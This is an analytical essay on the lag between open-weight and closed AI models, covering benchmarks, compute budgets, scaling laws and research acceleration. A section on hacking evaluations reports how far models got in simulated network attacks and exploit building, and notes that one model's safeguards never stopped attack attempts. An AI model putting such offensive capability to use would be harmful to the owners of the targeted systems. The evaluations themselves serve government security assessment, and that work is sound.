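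Luck can also lengthen the measured lag between closed and open-weight models, on both public and private tests. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Closed models get more chances at such a run because most benchmarks have results for more closed models than open-weight ones.

The public benchmarks have a different weakness in that developers report many of the scores themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, every score that marks an open-weight model first crossing a threshold is self-reported. Developers tend to report results under favourable settings, so self-reporting probably makes the lag on public benchmarks look shorter than it is.

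Most of these errors widen the difference between the two figures, so the true ratio is probably well below two. One check would use only the three public and three private benchmarks on which one independent tester ran every model in the same way. But the public ones contain only science or mathematics questions, while the private ones include machine-learning programming and long software tasks, so it would still be hard to tell whether a difference came from secrecy or subject matter.

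Public benchmarks still seem to understate the gap. CAISI, which didn't rely on outside hosts, also found open-weight models further behind on tests that their developers hadn't advertised. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag is even longer on real work, because closed labs have more business customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores.

### One model, near the frontier and far behind it

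Some tests show a large gap even though they are public. Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are good evidence of this, since the company had no reason to make its model look bad. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), reproduces them. The scores below are again percentages.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
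| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| PostTrain Bench v1.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| ProgramBench | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

K3.1 Pro is less than a point behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents realistic command-line tasks. But on ProgramBench, another coding test, Opus 5.5 scores twice as high as K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 score lower still, at 29.1% and 19.0%, while all three closed models in Moonshot's comparison score at least 50%.

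A composite index hides this unevenness. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model ranks lower on Agent Arena, which uses real users' sessions instead of set questions. Agent Arena looks for signs of success or failure, such as a user confirming that the job is done, complaining or correcting the agent, and estimates how far each model is above or below average. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model but 13th overall. However, ranks reveal little about the size of the gap, especially when closed labs enter many models.

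K3.1 Pro does much worse on sudo L7, a test of engineering judgement on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Its 60 tasks require an agent to choose between designs for an unfamiliar system, notice hidden risks and recognize when technically correct code shouldn't ship. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, compared with 45.6% for Opus 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But two closed models, Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored only 16.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of everybody else on this test, and whether a model's weights are public seems to matter much less.

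*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled experiment, giving 19 models the same 56 brain-imaging data-analysis tasks in two versions. The first version came with a protocol listing the software, steps and settings to use. The second gave only the goal, the data and the required output, so the model had to work out the procedure. Without the protocol, scores fell by an average of 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 1 for the 11 closed models, and by 0.38 for the eight open-weight models. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 0.15 to 0.29.

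The drop came mainly from multistep tasks. For the three best open-weight models, removing the protocol lowered scores by 0.61 on multistep analyses but by only 0.14 on tasks that needed a single operation.

This experiment mostly compares small models with large ones, so its results don't measure the gap at the frontier. Zhong and colleagues ran the open-weight models locally, and most of them were small. The best performer with a protocol was a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The experiment still shows what kind of help weaker models depend on, and many benchmarks provide that help by spelling out the task in detail.

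Open-weight models are also weaker at vision. Epoch AI photographed IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly and tested how well models could reason about the pictures. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Hacking and defence

Governments measure hacking ability with particular care because the lag between open and closed models is the time defenders have before anyone can download attack tools as good as today's best. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

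The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each aimed at a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tests whether models can plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, leaving it level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

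Kimi K3 got further on the same network but showed a similar weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 flaws into the most damaging kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while K3 did so for none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be part of the reason.

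GLM-5.3, released in August, is much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own figures, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, just above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On the Chrome exploits, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of attack building, it completed 130 tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

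Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its cybersecurity index, while AISI found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference, because most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure exploit building. Closed models had also improved in April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its narrower gap didn't show whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

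For an actual attacker, the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A model that trails the frontier can also still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

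The gap may have closed on defensive security work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala et al., 2026) tested 26 models on a routine job for security teams, which is to read a report about an attack, search system logs for traces of it and write a rule that detects it. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task and scores a task as zero if the model runs out, even if it had completed most of the steps. DeepSeek V4-Flash ran out on 12 of 50 tasks. When Garg and colleagues raised the limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62.

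With the higher limit, the small open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash came first with 0.74, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.72. The best closed models were Grok 4.6 with 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.69. The order at the top means little, since GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.70 in another run. But the GLM-5.3-Flash run cost $2, compared with $50 for Opus 5. The comparison leaves out the newest closed models of the time, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it shows parity with models slightly behind the frontier.

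Like the message limit, length caps in other tests can make a slow model look weak. AISI checked for this by raising its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

Across all these tests, the gap is smallest on science and mathematics questions, bug fixing, well-specified command-line tasks, finding software vulnerabilities and writing detection rules, where the best open-weight models are level with closed ones or a few months behind. The gap is largest on building exploits, long attacks, engineering judgement and scientific analysis without instructions. Six months or more seems a fair estimate for those of these skills where anyone has measured the lag in time.

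The harder tasks seem alike in that the model has to decide for itself what to do next and early mistakes spoil later steps. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since K3.1 Pro scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's internal test of long coding jobs. Another common explanation is that developers train most on tasks that a computer can mark, but that can't be the whole explanation because a computer can also check whether an exploit works.

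Many users don't need the most capable model. AI researchers were still choosing GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to work with, according to the Interconnects article *GLM-5.3*.

### Models that the public can't use

Closed labs also have unreleased models, which rarely appear in comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never opened to the public, is a partial exception because some outside testers had access. Epoch AI found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. On the Chrome exploits, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 38.1% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could use.

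Holding a model back shortens the public lag without bringing the developers any closer together. If both sides wait before releasing a finished model, then

lag between developers = public lag + closed lab's delay − open developer's delay

Suppose the public lag is three months. If the closed lab waited two months to release its finished model and the open-weight developer waited half a month, the closed lab's actual lead was four and a half months.

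Safety testing now delays releases on both sides. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing their releases over security risks. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and later held back the weights of GLM-5.4 as well.

Such delays are not new, however. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A constant delay makes the closed labs' real lead longer than the public lag, but it doesn't affect whether the lag is growing or shrinking. A change in the delay could affect that trend, but it would be hard to detect because labs seldom publish when they finished training a model.

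## How much does the closed labs' extra computing power buy?

Closed labs train their models with roughly ten times as much computing power as the leading open-weight developers. At the rate AI improved until 2024, a tenfold deficit would have put a developer about eleven months behind, which is longer than most measurements of the gap. Progress has since sped up, so the same deficit may now put a developer only about five months behind. In that case, computing power could account for most of the gap.

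### Why each improvement costs more than the last

The usual measure of a model's errors in pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and one of 10% gives 2.30. The loss is the average of these values over many tokens, preferably from text the model hasn't seen, and lower is better.

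In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the compute, data and parameters that go into a model. (The podcast CoRecursive reprints their charts.) For a developer who divides the compute sensibly between model size and data, the relationship looks like this:

loss = E + k / C^0.15

C is the training compute, k is a constant, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent of 0.15 follows from the results of the Chinchilla study, and other studies give somewhat different values.

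Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a loss 0.50 above the floor E. Ten times the compute reduces that gap to 0.35, a hundred times to 0.25, and a thousand times to 0.18. So the first tenfold increase removes 0.15, the second 0.10 and the third 0.07, although each takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before.

The gap therefore depends on the ratio between two budgets, not the difference. With the same methods, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up with a loss about 40% further above the floor, whether the leader spends ten million dollars or ten billion. Labs keep paying for small reductions in loss because better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills have come with them, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

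### Training compute, model by model

Estimates of training compute for open-weight models are fairly reliable because developers usually publish the number of active parameters and often the number of training tokens. Kimi K2 had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). At 6 operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 on about as many tokens again to make K2.5, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

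The training compute of closed models is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI calls its figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 speculative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a "speculative guesstimate" that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

| Model | Type | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
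|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | closed | September 2024 (preview) | 4 × 10²⁵, speculative |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | open-weight | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, speculative |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | July 2026 | 1–3 × 10²⁵, assuming 15.5–50 trillion tokens |

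By these figures, GPT-5 used 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, though both came out months after GPT-5. If the GPT-5 estimate is three times too high, the ratios fall to about four and five. "Roughly tenfold" is a fair summary of the gap, but the true ratio could easily be half or double that.

The training compute estimate for Kimi K3 is based on its 104 billion active parameters, which Moonshot lists on the download page, and a guess at the number of training tokens. The low end assumes that K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2. Even the high end is less than half the estimate for GPT-5, a model almost a year older.

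The training compute of the newest closed models can only be estimated by extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. If OpenAI kept to that rate after GPT-5, its newest model in November 2026 used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 to 43 times as much as Kimi K3. This comparison leaves out the additional reinforcement learning in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would narrow the gap.

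### The budget behind the final run

Final training runs are a small part of what labs do with their chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. At that rate, 1.7 million of them could do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a day. In theory, they could repeat GPT-5's training run in little more than a day and Kimi K2.5's in under two and a half hours.

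No lab could realistically put all its compute into one training run, because a run can't spread efficiently across every data centre and customers need much of the capacity. Final runs clearly leave most of the compute for other work. After serving customers, most of the rest goes to experiments. Researchers try a change on a small model, repeat the test on a larger one if it helps, and discard most of the ideas. A lab with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test each one on much larger models.

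The size of the test models matters because some improvements show up only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts might save only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer who can run only small tests might discard such an idea.

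Developers that follow the leading labs still spend heavily on experiments, even though they can read other labs' papers. Epoch AI compared what two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), spent on computing for research with the estimated cost of their final training runs. It matched each period of spending to models released a quarter later, since developers pay for research months before a model comes out. Both companies spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

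The difference in total budgets is at least as large as the difference in training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison uses these two companies because they disclose their finances. They are much smaller than Alibaba, which also publishes weights, so the gap between the closed labs and the best-funded open-weight developers is probably narrower.

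Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Their share had been falling, and was smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. It is split among cloud services and all of China's AI developers, so Moonshot or DeepSeek can have only a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had access to somewhat less than half of the world's total.

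However, the computing power a lab owns is an imperfect guide to what it can use. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, while a large part of Google's goes to outside customers and other internal uses. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and a count of chips owned by Chinese companies leaves these out.

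Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Open-weight developers would have to increase their own spending at the same rate to keep the ratio between the two constant.

Some evidence suggests that progress depends on a lab's total research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 next to the length of tasks its models could complete. Both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. The paper's economic model implies that slower growth in compute would slow the growth in task length proportionally. But the chart can't show that compute caused the progress, because almost any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will line up like this.

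### From a compute ratio to months

Converting a compute deficit into a lag requires one more number, the factor *g* by which effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If both sides grow at the same rate and one has *R* times less, then it is now where the leader was some time ago:

lag in years = log *R* / log *g*

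With tenfold growth per year, a tenfold deficit equals a lag of one year, while a four-month lag would correspond to a deficit of only about 2.2 times. If the deficit is tenfold but the lag is only four months, something else must make up for the remaining factor of 4.6.

Published growth rates give a similar answer. Training compute grew 4.4-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* started from the Chinchilla formula and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives a *g* of about 12, so a tenfold compute deficit amounts to an 11-month lag. Epoch AI puts the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at 6 to 12 months, and over that range the lag varies only from about 10 to 13 months.

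The choice of lag matters more than the growth rate. This table takes *g* as 12.4 and the real deficit as tenfold:

| Measured lag | Deficit that would produce it | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (best open-weight model, 3 December 2026) | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 4 months (Epoch's average for early 2026) | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 months (the same average under a stricter rule) | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 6.6 | 1.5 |

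Compute explains nearly all of the lag if private benchmarks are the most accurate measure. If the headline figures are right instead, open-weight developers get four or five times as much out of each unit of compute as closed labs do. Better algorithms, copying and distillation could explain the difference. Epoch AI guesses that distillation alone could narrow a tenfold gap "several times", though not close it.

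DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview 4.3 months later with about a tenth of the compute, if the guess for o1's compute is right. Ordinary algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 over that time, which leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. DeepSeek knew that the reasoning approach worked before it trained R1, which must have saved it a lot of trial and error.

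Kimi's development provides a rough check on the growth rate. Moonshot says K3 converts compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. K3 also used between 3 and 10 times as much compute, depending on the number of tokens. Effective compute therefore grew between 8-fold and 26-fold in a year, a range that includes a *g* of 12.

### Why a tenfold deficit may now cost less time

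The growth rates above come mostly from the years before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times faster than before. This held for three of four measures, but the fourth, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI says it can't estimate the growth rate precisely.

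Faster progress shortens the lag that a given compute deficit causes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier used to rise by 6 points a year while effective compute grew about 12-fold, so a tenfold compute advantage added about 5.5 points. The frontier now rises by 14 points a year. If ten times the compute still adds 5.5 points, that advantage amounts to just under five months of progress instead of eleven, and a tenfold deficit would be enough to explain a four-month lag.

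Epoch's average gap for early 2026 was 8 points, more than a tenfold deficit in computing power would produce on this calculation. The closed labs, rather than the open-weight developers, would then need some further advantage, such as better data, to account for the difference.

The weak point is the assumption that ten times as much compute still adds the same number of points. Reinforcement learning took little compute when labs first used it for reasoning, so followers could reproduce much of the early gain without much compute. That fits the shorter estimate. But labs were scaling it up very fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within a year or two. Now that reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute, a tenfold compute advantage may add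 more points than it did when labs used the compute almost entirely for pretraining.

A tenfold deficit therefore probably corresponds to a lag of between five months and a year. The lag is short largely because it depends on the logarithm of the deficit. Even at the slower growth rate, doubling the deficit adds just over three months. If closed labs' compute grew fourfold a year and open-weight developers' only threefold, the lag would lengthen by about six weeks a year, which could easily go unnoticed among the jumps that come with each release.

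Epoch AI interprets the evidence up to April 2026 similarly. It guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same because the gap in their overall compute has too. The gap in training compute alone has grown, though not dramatically.

### Large runs that produced ordinary models

Compute doesn't guarantee a good model. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used nearly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but many users found it disappointing, according to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was clearly better.

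The scaling law still held for GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5's pretraining loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which was released 14 months later. GPT-4.5 predicted text very well, but it lacked the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers.

GPT-4o and o3, by contrast, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica points out. The frontier takes about a year and a half to rise by those 22 points. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

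xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are also "probably inefficient" for their size, in the view of Epoch AI, which makes the same guess about Doubao Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, instead of publishing its weights as planned.

These failures limit the scaling argument but don't refute it. A bigger pretraining run reliably lowers the loss, but a lab also needs the right data and post-training to turn that lower loss into ability. A large budget helps here too, because it pays for several attempts. OpenAI could recover from a disappointing GPT-4.5 much more easily than a small company could recover from a failed run that had used most of its chips for months.

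### OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers use such figures to agree on common safety limits. He acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

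GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses mean that a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50%, respectively.

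Most of the improvement is very recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. That multiple depends on the fit, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

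If compute grows by a constant factor each year, loss should fall by a little less every year, so the scaling law alone wouldn't produce this pattern. OpenAI must have increased compute unusually fast, found much better methods, or fixed earlier problems.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues for the last explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, the steep line shows a backlog of ideas and unused compute arriving at once. This seems the most natural reading, because loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also suggests that the pace will slow when the backlog runs out.

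Part of the bend may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token unless corrected for. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

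Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, according to Techkoll. The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's base models improved little, apart from GPT-4.5, and most of its progress came from post-training. This gave open-weight developers an opportunity to concentrate on learning the new post-training methods, since the base models they had to match were hardly improving. Since early 2026 they have had to catch up on both pretraining and post-training, and a tenfold larger computing budget helps most predictably in pretraining.

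The closed labs' extra computing power hasn't yet produced a visible jump in the frontier. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens when they reason, and that OpenAI's models have varied in the balance between that skill and raw prediction. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the related point that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Falling loss therefore doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models, though it may be an early sign of a wider one.

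Only OpenAI could put Kimi K3 on the same chart, because the test code is private. Kimi K3's weights are public, but OpenAI would have to correct for the different tokens and for the effects of post-training.

### Using models to speed up research

Closed labs also use computing power to run their own models as research assistants. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much this speeds up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

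The estimate of "twice as fast" is uncertain. METR measured a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

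Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, Cotra estimates that the gains from better methods must grow two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments isn't growing any faster, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

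Open-weight developers can also use AI for research, including the closed labs' public models. But closed labs can use stronger models before release, and Epoch AI points out that they can run more copies. These advantages could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of computing power stays fixed.

Suppose closed models start 8 points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year. If the closed labs double their pace and the open-weight developers don't, the gap after one year is 22 points. The backward-looking lag would then be about nine months, up from seven, but open-weight developers would need 19 months to reach the level the closed labs had at that point. The backward-looking lag would understate the change because the closed labs would also be gaining more points each month.

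*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), by the blogger nostalgebraist, offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each lab sped up only once, and by a similar amount. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, but it credits AI with most of the current acceleration, and its reasons for doing so are redacted.

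An advantage from AI-assisted research could keep growing as the closed labs' models improve, but open-weight developers can reproduce a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning if they can pay for the compute. Moonshot's heavy post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they have already begun.

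## Can better algorithms make up for less computing power?

Better algorithms help open-weight developers keep pace with the closed labs, but they probably don't close much of the gap, because the closed labs can use most of the same methods. If open-weight models trail by only three or four months, their developers may be getting four or five times as much out of each unit of compute as the closed labs do. DeepSeek and Moonshot have documented large efficiency gains, but so far these look more like the field's normal rate of progress than an advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

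### Who gains more from a new method?

In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed a simple test: an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the developer with more. If each side's effective compute is its compute *C* times its efficiency *E*, then

effective gap = (*C* closed / *C* open) × (*E* closed / *E* open)

A method that doubles *E* for everybody leaves the second fraction unchanged, so a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

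Algorithmic progress shared by both sides does shorten the lag in months, however. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and algorithms never improve, a tenfold compute deficit amounts to a lag of nearly 19 months. If algorithmic efficiency also grows 2.8-fold a year for both sides, the lag falls to 11 months, even though the capability gap at any given moment stays the same.

Ho first considers whether poorer labs can invent better methods faster. They have more reason to economise, and they lose less when an untested design fails because their training runs are much smaller. DeepSeek has produced several good ideas, including a compressed form of attention memory and GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ones, such as the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models), save more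 compute in larger training runs. Rich labs can also pay researchers more. According to Ho, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Rich labs also have a better record of algorithmic discoveries. Modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho concedes that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but still thinks the richer labs are more likely to innovate faster.

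Copying looks more promising for the poorer side, since a follower can skip many of the failed experiments. Ho's main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came close to reproducing it with a program called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's estimate used about half as much compute. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute.

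The o1 case also shows how quickly rich labs can copy. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a rumour about an internal result and the second is based on a release date, but they give no reason to think poorer labs copy faster.

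Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold deficit in computing power. Even a developer who learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. An economic study of how much companies gain from their rivals' research found that a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Ho admits that this isn't directly comparable, but it doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold difference.

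Publication may favour the closed labs, which can read open papers but reveal little of their own work. An open paper can still narrow the gap if the closed labs had already made the same discovery privately, because then only other open-weight developers learn from it. Outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

### Using less of a larger network

A mixture of experts reduces computation by using only a small part of the network for each token. Kimi K2 sends each token through 8 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, and K3 uses 16 of 896. A dense network with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 27 times as many operations per token as K3. That figure overstates the saving because the dense network would probably also perform better. A fair comparison would measure how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss.

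Very sparse networks are difficult to train. The experts sit on many different chips, so the chips spend much of their time passing data to each other. *LatentMoE* (Nvidia, January 2026) proposes compressing the list of numbers that represents a token before sending it to the experts. K3 cuts this list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. That halves both the traffic and the weight data each expert has to load, which leaves room for twice as many experts. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3's version as essentially the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

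The router can also send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives many tokens early in training improves, so the router sends it even more, while others go untrained. DeepSeek corrected this in V3 by raising or lowering each expert's score by a fixed amount after every training step. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that this stops working well with nearly 900 experts because large corrections overshoot and small ones take too long. Moonshot instead calculates the size of the correction directly from the latest batch of scores.

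### Making long texts cheaper

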